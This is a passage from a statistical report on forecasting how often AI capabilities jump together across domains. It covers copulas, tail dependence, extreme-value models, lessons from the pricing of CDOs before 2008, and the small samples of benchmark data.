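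A surprise in loss is therefore evidence of a surprise in the ECI, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the two sources vary together. Suppose that each contributes equally to the year-to-year variation in ECI growth. If they vary independently, surprises in loss and in the ECI will correlate at about 0.71. If good years for one tend to be good years for the other, with a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.87. If developers tend to advance one by neglecting the other, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.5. In that case the ECI would also vary less than with independent sources, so it could stay close to its trend while the sources themselves changed a great deal.

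## What do copulas and tail dependence add to a correlation?

The correlation between two series' surprises, such as the 0.71 calculated for log-perplexity and the ECI, isn't enough to work out how often both will jump in the same year. A correlation is an average over all years, and most years are ordinary. A pair of series that always jump together can have the same correlation as a pair whose jumps are unrelated. Copulas and tail dependence let a forecaster tell these cases apart by describing how the series depend on each other in extreme years.

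For example, suppose that mathematics and software each have an ordinary surprise every year, with a standard deviation of 1, plus a 5% chance each year of a jump of 4. If the ordinary surprises correlate at 0.76 and the jumps are independent, the total surprises correlate at 0.43. They also correlate at 0.43 if the ordinary surprises are independent and the jumps always coincide. But a jump in mathematics leaves the chance of a jump in software at 5% in the first case and raises it to 100% in the second.

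*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces common mistakes about correlation to the assumption that all data behave like the normal distribution and its close relatives, for which correlation is a natural measure of dependence.

Malevergne and Sornette (2002) warn in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* that calculating the correlation from extreme years alone gives a biased answer. If two normally distributed series correlate at 0.7, their correlation is only about 0.34 in the years when the first is in its top 5%, even though the relationship between them hasn't changed. The first series varies much less within those years, so noise accounts for a larger share of the variation in the second.

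### Sklar's theorem

Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, separates a joint distribution into two parts. One is the set of marginals, which describe how each series behaves by itself. The other is the copula, which describes how they depend on one another. For two series *X* and *Y*,

*F*(*x*, *y*) = *C*(*F*ₓ(*x*), *F*ᵧ(*y*))

Here *F*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that *X* is at most *x* and *Y* is at most *y*. The marginals *F*ₓ(*x*) and *F*ᵧ(*y*) are the chances of each event separately, and *C* is the copula. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula satisfies the equation.

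The theorem also works in reverse, so a copula can join any marginals. To simulate two domains with a Gaussian copula, a forecaster draws two correlated normal numbers, converts each to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the domain's own distribution. Suppose the draws are 1.8 for mathematics and 0.5 for software, which are the 96th and 69th percentiles. If each domain jumps in its top 5% of years, mathematics jumps and software doesn't. The two distributions can have different shapes, and the forecaster can change one without changing the copula.

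The chance that both domains jump is 1 − 2 × 0.95 + *C*(0.95, 0.95). A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7 gives 2.0%, compared with 0.25% if the domains are independent and 5% if they always jump together.

Transforming a metric, for example with a logit, doesn't change the copula as long as higher values stay higher. But the scale on which a forecaster fits the trend still matters, because it changes the residuals and so can change their copula.

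### Tail dependence and two copulas

Tail dependence describes what happens to the chance of a joint extreme as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter. We take the chance that *Y* is in its top 5% given that *X* is in its own top 5%, then do the same for the top 1%, the top 0.1% and so on. The coefficient of tail dependence, *χ*, is the limit:

*χ* = lim P(*Y* above its *u*-th percentile | *X* above its *u*-th percentile) as *u* → 1

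The tail dependence coefficient *χ* is the limit of (1 − 2*u* + *C*(*u*, *u*)) ÷ (1 − *u*) as *u* approaches 1, where *C* is the copula, so it doesn't depend on the marginals. A *χ* of 0.4 means that when one series has an extremely rare high value, the other has an equally rare one about 40% of the time.

For the Gaussian copula, *χ* is zero at every correlation below one. The Student t copula has a second parameter besides the correlation *ρ*, called the degrees of freedom, *ν*. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its coefficient as

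*χ* = 2*T*(−√((*ν* + 1)(1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)))

where *T* is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with *ν* + 1 degrees of freedom. With *ρ* = 0.7 and *ν* = 4, the square root is 0.94. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom falls below −0.94 about 19.5% of the time, so *χ* is 0.39.

The table shows the chance that the second series is in its top group given that the first is, with the correlation fixed at 0.7.

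| Top group | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, *ν* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 39% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 27% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 4% | 39% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 39% |

Extremes can be dependent even when *χ* is zero. Under the Gaussian copula, for example, a 1-in-1,000 value in one series makes such a value in the other about 160 times as likely as it would be under independence.

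For jumps that happen in one year out of 20, the choice between these copulas matters less than the correlation. Switching from the Gaussian copula to the t copula raises the chance of a second jump from 39% to 48%. Krakauer's correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 depending on the period. If correlations between surprises were equally uncertain, the chance under the Gaussian copula alone could be from 20% to 64%. The copula matters more for rarer jumps and for larger groups of domains.

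The t copula produces joint extremes because both series share a source of volatility. To simulate it, we draw two correlated normal numbers and multiply both by the same random number, which is occasionally very large. Fewer degrees of freedom make large multipliers more common. Raising the degrees of freedom, *ν*, from four to ten lowers *χ* from 0.39 to 0.19, and as *ν* grows further the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

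The multiplier can make even uncorrelated series jump together. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of zero, *χ* is still 0.08. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* therefore concludes that tail dependence and linear correlation have no general relationship.

In a model of AI progress, the multiplier would represent an unusually eventful year for every domain. It enlarges negative surprises as well as positive ones, so the t copula makes joint slumps as likely as joint jumps. A new training method can cause a sudden joint rise, but it is harder to think of what would cause an equally sudden joint fall in the best available scores. The Hüsler–Reiss copula may be a better match because it has upper tail dependence but no lower tail dependence.

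### When the common factor has heavy tails

A factor model like the one for benchmark scores provides a more direct explanation of why domains might jump together. Suppose the surprise in each domain is

*X* = *λF* + *E*

where *F* is a common factor, *λ* is the domain's loading and *E* is its own noise. Suppose also that *F* and *E* both have power-law tails with the same exponent *α* and the same scale. The chance that either exceeds a large value *x* is then about *c* ÷ *x*^*α*, where *c* is a constant. A smaller *α* means a heavier tail, with more frequent huge values.

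With power-law tails, a very large surprise almost always has a single cause. One huge value is far more likely than two fairly large values that happen to coincide. The chance that *X* exceeds *x* is therefore close to the sum of two separate chances:

- The factor alone exceeds the threshold when *F* is above *x* ÷ *λ*, which has a probability of about *cλ*^*α* ÷ *x*^*α*.
- The noise alone exceeds it with a probability of about *c* ÷ *x*^*α*.

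The factor causes a share *λ*^*α* ÷ (1 + *λ*^*α*) of the extremes. When it does, it also pushes any other domain with the same loading over its threshold. When the noise is the cause, the other domain's chance of an extreme is close to zero. The tail dependence between the two domains is therefore

*χ* = *λ*^*α* ÷ (1 + *λ*^*α*)

Malevergne and Sornette derived this result for a stock and the whole market. If two series have different loadings, their tail dependence is the smaller of the two values the formula gives for them.

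For example, let *λ* be 1.5 and *α* be 3. Then *λ*³ is 3.375, and *χ* is 3.375 ÷ 4.375, or 0.77. If the factor and the noise have the same variance, the correlation between the two domains is *λ*² ÷ (1 + *λ*²), or 0.69. If the factor and the noise were normally distributed instead, the correlation would still be 0.69, but *χ* would be zero.

The answer also changes when the factor and the noise have different kinds of tail, as Malevergne and Sornette, in *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, show.

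| Common factor | Noise in each domain | Tail dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Thinner tail | 1 |
| Power law | Power law with the same exponent and scale | *λ*^*α* ÷ (1 + *λ*^*α*) |
| Thinner tail | Power law | 0 |
| Normal | Normal | 0 |

A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the largest leaps in AI come from causes that many domains share, such as a new way to train models, or from discoveries specific to one domain. Loadings estimated from ordinary benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases, because a factor that explains three quarters of the ordinary variation could still produce no joint extremes if the factor has a thin tail and the noise has a heavy one.

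The formula is a limit, so it can be inaccurate for a year that is only moderately rare. As *α* grows, the formula tends to one when the loading is above 1 and to zero when the loading is below 1. But Student's t distribution, Malevergne and Sornette's example, approaches the normal distribution as *α* grows, and normal distributions have no tail dependence. When the tails are nearly normal, the formula describes only events much rarer than one year in 20.

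### Several shared causes

AI capabilities probably have more than one common source, including pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Structured linear factor models for tail dependence* (Boulin and Bücher, 2025) gives a formula for tail dependence with several heavy-tailed factors. For each series, we calculate the share of extremes that each factor causes. The tail dependence between two series is the sum, over all factors, of the smaller of their two shares. The earlier formula is a special case where each domain's noise counts as its own factor.

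The shares below are invented.

| Domain | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Its own causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Software | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Writing | 50% | 10% | 40% |

For mathematics and software, the smaller shares are 20% and 50%, which add up to a *χ* of 0.70. For mathematics and writing, they are 20% and 10%, so *χ* is 0.30.

The same rule works for larger groups. Given an extreme jump in mathematics, the chance that software and writing both make equally rare jumps is 0.30, the same as for writing alone, because any shock large enough to affect both mathematics and writing also affects software. Multiplying the separate conditional chances, 0.70 for software and 0.30 for writing, would give 0.21, which is too low.

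### An example from the stock market

Malevergne and Sornette applied the factor model to 12 large American stocks from 1991 to 2000. They point out that tail dependence is essentially impossible to estimate directly, because the number of observations falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The model's formula needs only the tail exponent and a comparison of the stock's large moves with the market's, and both can be estimated from much more of the data.

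For large losses, their estimates of tail dependence with the S&P 500 index ranged from 0.04 for Texaco and Philip Morris to 0.17 for Texas Instruments. They then built a portfolio from the four stocks with the lowest estimates. Only one of its large drops coincided with a large drop in the index, though a forecaster relying only on the portfolio's 0.52 correlation with the index might have expected more.

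They also checked estimates of this kind against the market's ten largest losses between 1962 and 2000, which they had left out of the calibration. The estimates matched well, apart from a bias that they attribute to the crash of October 1987, when stocks fell together more than the model implied. This is a problem for using the method to forecast a broad capability jump, because such a jump may also depart from the usual pattern.

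### Between independence and full dependence

A *χ* of zero covers everything from complete independence to a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.99. Treating such series as tail dependent is also a mistake because, as Ferreira notes, it exaggerates the risk of joint extremes. Statisticians have developed other tools for the cases in between.

*Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values* (Ledford and Tawn, 1996) measures how quickly joint extremes become rarer as the thresholds rise. If each series has probability *p* of exceeding its threshold, the probability that both do is roughly proportional to *p*^(1/*η*), apart from a term that changes slowly, where the coefficient *η* is at most 1. If one series is extreme, the probability that the other is too is roughly proportional to *p*^(1/*η* − 1).

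| *η* | Joint extremes | Chance of a second extreme when the threshold becomes ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tail dependent | Stays about the same |
| 0.85 | More common than under independence, but fading | Falls by about a third |
| 0.5 | About as common as under independence | Falls tenfold |
| Below 0.5 | Rarer than under independence | Falls more than tenfold |

For a Gaussian copula, *η* is (1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2, so an *η* of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. In the earlier table, the Gaussian chance fell from 27% to 16% between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 thresholds, a drop of about 40%. This is slightly more than a third because of the slowly changing term.

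Ledford and Tawn's coefficient describes years in which *every* series is extreme, but a broad capability jump may require only four of six domains. Heffernan and Tawn's *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values* (2004) describes how the other series behave when one is extreme, whether or not they are extreme too.

They first put every series on a common scale, on which the chance of exceeding a high value *y* is about *e*^−*y*. A 1-in-1,000 event is then at about 6.9. When one series has a high value *y*, the model for another is

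other series = *ay* + *y*^*b* × *Z*

The number *a* determines how far the other series tends to rise with the extreme one, *b* determines how its spread changes, and *Z* is a residual. The two series are tail dependent when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and an extreme value in one has no effect on the other when *a* and *b* are both 0. A Gaussian copula with a positive correlation has *a* = *ρ*² and *b* = ½.

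At a correlation of 0.7, *a* is 0.49, so the other series rises about half as fast on this scale. When one series has a 1-in-1,000 value, the median value of the other is about a 1-in-65 value. If the first value is 1,000 times rarer, at 1 in a million, the other's median is only about 35 times rarer, at 1 in 2,300. The other domains still do unusually well in such a year, but they lag further behind the leading domain as its jump becomes more extreme.

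To estimate the chance of a broad jump with this model, a forecaster would:

1. Draw an extreme value for one domain, such as mathematics.
2. Draw a set of residuals for the other domains from past extreme years, keeping the residuals from each year together.
3. Use the equation to calculate a value for each of the other domains.
4. Count how many domains exceed their thresholds, and repeat many times.

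The forecaster would do this for each domain, counting each simulated year only under the domain with the most extreme value. They would then weight the results by how often each domain is extreme.

Heffernan and Tawn tried the model on five air pollutants measured in Leeds between 1994 and 1998. High ozone tended to accompany high nitrogen dioxide in early summer but not in winter, when sunlight is too weak to drive the reactions that form ozone. Dependence between some pollutants was also much stronger at extreme levels than at ordinary ones. An analyst who pooled the seasons would have missed the seasonal difference. AI data have a similar problem if reinforcement learning has changed which capabilities improve together. They also include far fewer extreme years to draw residuals from.

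### Pricing pooled loans before 2008

Banks had much more data than AI forecasters do, but the dependence between rare events still caused them serious trouble. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they pooled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the senior tranche lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical senior tranche as about 80% of the pool, so it lost nothing until the pool's losses exceeded 20%.

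The value of the senior tranche depended on the chance of many defaults at once, just as the odds of a broad capability jump depend on the chance of many jumps at once. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the standard method to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who modelled large pools of loans between 1987 and 1991. For a large pool of equal loans that each default with probability *p*, the chance that the share of defaults is at most *x* is

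Φ((√(1 − *ρ*) × Φ⁻¹(*x*) − Φ⁻¹(*p*)) ÷ √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is the correlation between the values of any two borrowers' assets. If each loan has a 2% chance of default, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | Average share of defaults | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 1 in 146 |
| 0.6 | 2% | 1 in 40 |

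An analyst who knew every borrower's default risk exactly could still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of nearly 200 if they confused a correlation of 0.1 with one of 0.3.

*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) extended this kind of model to the timing of defaults. It derived each borrower's distribution of survival times from market prices and joined these distributions with a copula. The idea came from actuaries, who had used copulas to model how the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. The Gaussian copula became the standard choice because it was familiar, easy to compute and similar to models that banks already used.

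The model's weaknesses were well known before the crisis. If it had been right, a single correlation would have reproduced the market prices of every tranche of a CDO, but analysts always needed a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the middle ones. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, found that even specialists who had helped develop the model disliked it. They kept using it partly because accountants and risk managers relied on it to decide whether a trade had made a profit. In 2007 and 2008, the cost of insuring the safest tranches rose so high that no correlation could reproduce it.

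The copula's missing tail dependence was only part of the problem. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the banks' own specialists in CDOs built from company debt lost a lot of money, but not enough to bring down a global bank. The losses large enough to do that came from CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities. Rating agencies had little data on how these securities would default together, so they relied largely on judgement and chose correlations similar to those they used for companies. In 2001, for example, Standard & Poor's assumed 0.3 for securities from the same sector. Donnelly and Embrechts describe how lending standards were also falling, which made the estimates of individual default risk too low as well. A t copula would not have corrected the correlations or the default risks.

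The most useful lesson for an AI forecaster is to check whether the same correlation fits both jumps in a few domains and jumps in many. A Gaussian copula may match how often two domains jump together but predict far too few years with four or more jumps. It would then be wrong in the same way it was for senior tranches. A forecaster should also allow the marginals and the correlation to change together. A new training method could make jumps more likely in each domain and also more likely to coincide, much as the housing downturn made mortgage defaults both more common and more likely to happen together.

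AI forecasters don't face the pressure banks did to agree on a single model. A bank that used a different copula from its competitors could have trouble hedging its trades or recording a profit, but a forecaster can easily try several and report how much the answer changes.

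## Can joint jumps be estimated from the data that exist?

Too few jumps have been recorded to estimate directly how often AI capabilities jump together. A forecaster can borrow data from other technologies, count smaller surprises or start from assumptions about the causes. With each of these methods, the answer depends on guesses that can hardly be checked against the available data.

### Two jumps in forty releases

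Suppose a forecaster has mathematics and software scores for 40 frontier releases and defines a jump as a residual in the top 5%. Only two releases will count as jumps in mathematics. If one of those two also counts as a jump in software, the estimated chance of a software jump given a mathematics jump is 50%.

The exact 95% interval for that estimate runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. It includes the 5% expected under independence, as well as the 39% and 48% that the Gaussian and t copulas give at a correlation of 0.7. If neither mathematics jump had coincided with a software jump, the interval would be 0% to 84%. If both had, it would be 16% to 100%, which would exclude independence.

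With ten mathematics jumps, four of them shared with software, the interval would narrow to 12–74%. Observing ten jumps would take about 200 releases. To tell the two copulas apart, a forecaster would need an interval of about nine points either way, which would take roughly 120 jumps and 2,400 releases, or 120 years at 20 frontier releases a year.

Counting whole years is no better, because the ECI data cover only about five. The 95% interval for the annual probability of a broad jump would be 0% to 52% if none of those years contained one, and 0.5% to 72% if one year did.

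### Why forty releases count for less than forty

Real data contain less information than 40 clean pairs of scores, partly because each benchmark is sensitive to jumps for only a short time. At the recent rate of progress, for example, the best score on ARC-AGI would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months. A jump outside that period would barely change the score.

Few models have been scored on both benchmarks in any given pair. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has scores for about a fifth of the possible combinations of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks. If the missing scores were distributed at random, two benchmarks would have about seven models in common, and 5% of seven is about a third of one model. The actual overlaps are uneven, and 20 of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's time horizon data.

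The series also cover different dates. OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures include only 13 models, so a comparison with any other series can use at most those 13.

Many releases aren't independent either, because developers often build several models on one base model, and an unusually good base could raise all their scores. If both mathematics jumps came from the same base, the forecaster would have only one independent observation. Even if software also jumped that time, the interval would be 2.5% to 100%.

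The frontier also includes only record scores, so it leaves out every model that falls short of the best so far. After GPT-4 set its ECI record, the series gained no new point for almost a year. *On the records* (2017), which compares records in sport, games, biological evolution and technology, notes that changes in population size also affect how records progress.

In AI, the population size is the number of models. Suppose developers release 40 models a year instead of 10, with the same average ability and the same spread. The expected best score rises from 1.5 to 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The best score would rise on every benchmark at once, so it could look like a small broad jump even though the typical model hadn't improved.

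### Cost data from other technologies

Other technologies have longer histories, and researchers have tested forecasts on many of them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, including transistors, solar modules and beer. Many of the series have only 15 to 20 points, so the two researchers pooled the series.

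Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. They tested this model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each up to 20 years ahead, using the average change and volatility estimated from the previous five yearly changes. To put the errors on one scale, they divided each by the technology's volatility and by a factor for the length of the forecast. The scaled errors matched the distribution the model predicted, with little evidence of heavy-tailed shocks.

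Their estimates give a rough idea of the marginal probability of a jump. The last column below shows the chance that a technology makes at least one extra year of progress in a given year, assuming normally distributed shocks.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in log cost | Standard deviation | Chance of an extra year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2% |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 3% |
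| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 12% |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 25% |

A marginal of 5% a year for an AI capability is within this range, although costs are only a loose guide to benchmark scores.

The study doesn't provide a joint probability. Farmer and Lafond call their model "correlated" because a technology's shock in one year resembles its shock in the year before. They don't model shocks that several technologies share. When they calculate the chance that solar modules become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor, they assume the two costs move independently.

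Assuming independence matters little when comparing two costs, because shared shocks partly cancel. With their estimates for solar, it has about a 66% chance of being cheaper by 2030 than a competitor that starts at a third of solar's 2013 cost, doesn't improve and is equally volatile. A correlation of 0.5 between the shocks raises this only to 72%. But shared shocks make it much more likely that both technologies jump together. At the same correlation, under a Gaussian copula, the chance that both have a top-5% year is about five times as high as under independence.

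Researchers could use the same data to look for shared shocks. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and energy prices could plausibly have moved many of those costs together. Their statistical tests simulate each technology separately, so the tests would miss these shared movements and may also overstate how much independent evidence the pooled errors contain.

Later work from the same group has mostly not addressed the question. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) forecasts costs for 51 products and technologies from cumulative production instead of time. Its basic equation includes a random shock for each technology but no shock shared by several technologies.

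*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) studies how to divide investment between two technologies whose costs fall as production grows. It acknowledges that real projects have correlated shocks and spillovers, but generally assumes no correlation for simplicity. Its results suggest one reason why jumps in different domains might not coincide. When investment makes a technology improve faster, a small change in conditions can make it best to move most of the money abruptly from one technology to the other. An AI developer that did this could cause a jump in one domain and a slowdown in another.

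*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how widely people will use technologies that follow an S-curve, which is a different question from whether joint jumps can be estimated. A factor analysis of industrial production, cited in Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress*, is more promising because it separates shocks to single sectors from shocks to the whole economy. A similar analysis of technology costs would at least measure how large the shared shocks usually are.

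### Links between technologies in patent data

Researchers who study patents model how technologies affect each other. When a patent cites an earlier one from another field, it suggests that knowledge moved between the fields. *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (2017) uses citations to map these flows between 29 domains and tests whether earlier data can predict later links.

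Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, found that domains linked by citations tend to develop together, and that the network of links helps predict future patenting. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) uses data on 128 technology sectors to estimate how innovation in one sector responds to shocks elsewhere, through both direct and indirect links.

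These studies are good evidence against treating technologies as independent, but they measure how many patents inventors produce, not how well the technologies perform. Inventors in a field could file twice as many patents without any product suddenly improving. Citation counts also depend on patent law and how examiners work. A correlation between ordinary changes in patenting across fields also doesn't show how often extreme changes coincide.

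### Inventions that moved several measures

AI Impacts' survey comes closer, because it records jumps in performance and the events that caused them. Of its 38 historical trends, 20 had at least one jump worth ten years of progress. The survey records 88 jumps in total, 39 of them worth more than a century of progress. AI Impacts judged 14 of those 39 to be clear departures from a well-defined trend, and those 14 jumps were caused by ten events.

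*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that clear jumps worth a century of progress occur at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this rate is more like an upper limit than an average.

Several of the ten events moved more than one measure. Most also had a related measure that they left alone.

| Event | Measures that jumped | Related measures without a clear jump |
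|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Tonnage and displacement | Speed |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | Speed of messages over about 1,400 words |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads | – |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | Cost-effectiveness |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads | Speed of passengers |

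The measures that jumped together were nearly the same measure. A much larger ship has both a higher tonnage and a higher displacement, and a bomber that crosses the Atlantic quickly can carry either passengers or bombs. Mathematics, software and biology have much less in common. Grace also points out that anyone can define as many similar measures as they like, so the number of events is more informative than the number of jumps.

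Rockets are a better analogy for general-purpose AI, because one technology improved several things. In 1942, the V-2 rocket put the altitude record 120 years ahead of its trend. Rockets didn't produce a jump in the speed of transatlantic payloads until 1957, because they lacked the range to cross the ocean before then. A general technology can therefore cause large jumps in two measures 15 years apart.

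Grace explains the 1919 flight in a similar way. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. AI could have thresholds like this. If many tasks require a model to work reliably for several hours, a model that becomes reliable enough could jump on all of them at once. This would be a broad jump if the tasks covered several domains, but we can't learn from the historical cases how many domains share a threshold.

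The survey includes only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a ten-year jump. Of the survey's 38 trends, 15 had sharp changes in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace cautions that this was a quick observation, but it suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should also take seriously the possibility of a lasting change in the rate of progress.

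### How soon would an index show an acceleration?

Another approach is to wait for a broad acceleration and try to detect it early. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested this with simulated data. They created models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster, and benchmarks that became steadily harder. They combined the scores into one index and fitted a line with a single bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before it.

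With moderate noise, a doubling in the rate of progress was detectable within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

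The test also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 23%, even if the test never missed a real acceleration.

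On real data, the test found a bend in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Progress became 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold threshold, so the test would not have reported an acceleration.

The simulation gives each model a single capability number, so every acceleration in it is broad. It therefore can't show whether an index would distinguish a broad acceleration from one confined to mathematics and software. A forecaster could build a separate index for each of six domains, but false alarms would remain. If each index had a 38% false-alarm rate, at least four of the six would show a false acceleration 15% of the time if their errors were independent, and 38% of the time if their errors always coincided.

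The test also checks for a change in slope, so it could easily miss a one-off jump. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single bend the test checks for.

### What pooling, lower thresholds and prior assumptions can add

No published study appears to have fitted a copula or a multivariate extreme-value model to time series of technological progress. Researchers use these models mainly in fields with much more data. Ten years of daily stock prices, for example, contain about 2,500 observations, of which about 125 are in the top 5%.

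Tail dependence in financial data varies over time, so *Improving forecasting performance using covariate-dependent copula models* (2014) lets it change with other variables. Tail dependence between AI metrics could vary too, but 40 releases are too few to estimate even a constant value.

Pooling the domains makes the sample look much larger than it is. With six domains and two jumps in each, there are 12 jumps and 60 chances to check whether another domain jumped at the same release. But a single release that jumps in four domains accounts for 20 of the 60 chances, and 12 of those 20 count as joint jumps, because each of the four domains jumped alongside three others. If two releases did this and no other jumps coincided, the pooled estimate would be 40%. A formula that treated all 60 chances as independent would give an interval of 28% to 53%, even though all the joint jumps came from two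 releases.

Pooling also assumes that dependence is the same for every pair of domains, but it is unlikely to be the same for mathematics and software as for mathematics and writing. Farmer and Lafond made a similar simplification when they used one value for the correlation between successive years in all their technologies. Separate estimates would have been so noisy that a slightly wrong shared value gave better forecasts. But the shared value depended on how they estimated it. Averaging the individual estimates gave 0.25, while matching the overall forecast errors gave 0.63, and their tests rejected the lower value.

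Lower thresholds provide more observations from the same 40 releases. The interval column below assumes that the second series exceeds its threshold in half of the cases where the first does. The last two columns give the probability that the second series exceeds its threshold when the first does, under each of the two copulas at a correlation of 0.7.

| Threshold | Releases above it | 95% interval | Gaussian copula | t copula, *ν* = 4 |
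|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 2 | 1–99% | 39% | 48% |
| Top 20% | 8 | 16–84% | 56% | 58% |
| Top 50% | 20 | 27–73% | 75% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold narrows the interval, but it also makes the observations less relevant to rare jumps. The two copulas differ by only two percentage points at the top-20% threshold, but they give 16% and 40% for a 1-in-1,000 event. A forecaster who predicts rare jumps from moderately good releases is therefore relying on a choice of copula that they can't test with those releases.

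Prior assumptions can narrow the range further, but then they largely determine the answer. Suppose one forecaster starts with a 40% estimate of the chance that software jumps when mathematics does, and gives it the weight of ten observed jumps. After two mathematics jumps, one of them accompanied by a software jump, the estimate rises to 42%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 69%. Another forecaster, who starts at 10% with the same weight, ends at 17%, with an interval of 2% to 41%. Their estimates would come within five percentage points of each other only after about 50 mathematics jumps, or 1,000 releases.

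## How can the probability of a broad jump be calculated?

Forecasters can't read the probability of a broad jump off the historical record, but they can work out what a set of explicit assumptions implies. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the domains, the period, the size of a jump and the number of domains that must jump, before any new scores come in.
2. Fit a trend to each domain's past scores.
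3. Estimate each domain's marginal probability of a jump from how far its scores have strayed from the trend.
4. Choose a model of how jumps in different domains depend on each other.
5. Calculate the probability with a formula, or simulate many years and count.
6. Change the assumptions one at a time and report the range of answers.

### Trends and marginals

Fitting a trend is complicated because the scores often come from different tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats a score as the joint result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting method, a compute budget, a scoring procedure and a date. If a harder version replaces an old benchmark, the forecaster has to link the two using models scored on both, as the ECI does. Scores from the same source can also share errors. For example, if a testing firm gave every model a larger compute budget, scores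 in all six domains could rise in the same month, which would look exactly like a broad jump.

The slope of the trend is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If the true slope is 0.67 and a forecaster extends a line at 0.55, a model on the true trend will be 0.44 years ahead of that line after two years. A simulation should therefore draw a different slope from the interval in each run.

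The marginal probability of a jump in each domain depends on the spread of that domain's yearly surprises. If the surprises follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *σ* years of progress, the chance of a jump of at least *J* extra years is 1 − Φ(*J* ÷ *σ*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A standard deviation of 0.61 years gives a 5% chance of a jump of at least one year and a 21% chance of a jump of at least half a year.

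Five years of data give only a rough estimate of *σ*. If five yearly surprises had a standard deviation of 0.61, the 95% interval for the true value would run from about 0.37 to 1.75, and the chance of a one-year jump would range from 0.3% to 28%. The 5% used below and the other inputs are illustrative.

### A common shock, step by step

The simplest dependence model divides years into ordinary ones and ones with a shock that can affect every domain. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) builds on a classic version from reliability engineering, in which each of two components can fail from its own shock or from one that hits both. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) applies common shocks to banks' losses, with a separate probability that a shock reaches each type of loss. If shocks arrive at a rate of *λ* a year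 and reach series *i* and *j* with probabilities *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*, the covariance between their yearly counts is *λpᵢpⱼ*.

Suppose that a common shock occurs in 3% of years and makes each of the six domains jump with a probability of 0.8. Each domain's overall chance of a jump in any year is still 5%.

We first need the chance of a separate jump in a year without a shock. Shocks give each domain a 0.03 × 0.8 = 2.4% chance of jumping. The other 2.6% has to come from the 97% of years without a shock, so the chance in such a year is 0.026 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.7%.

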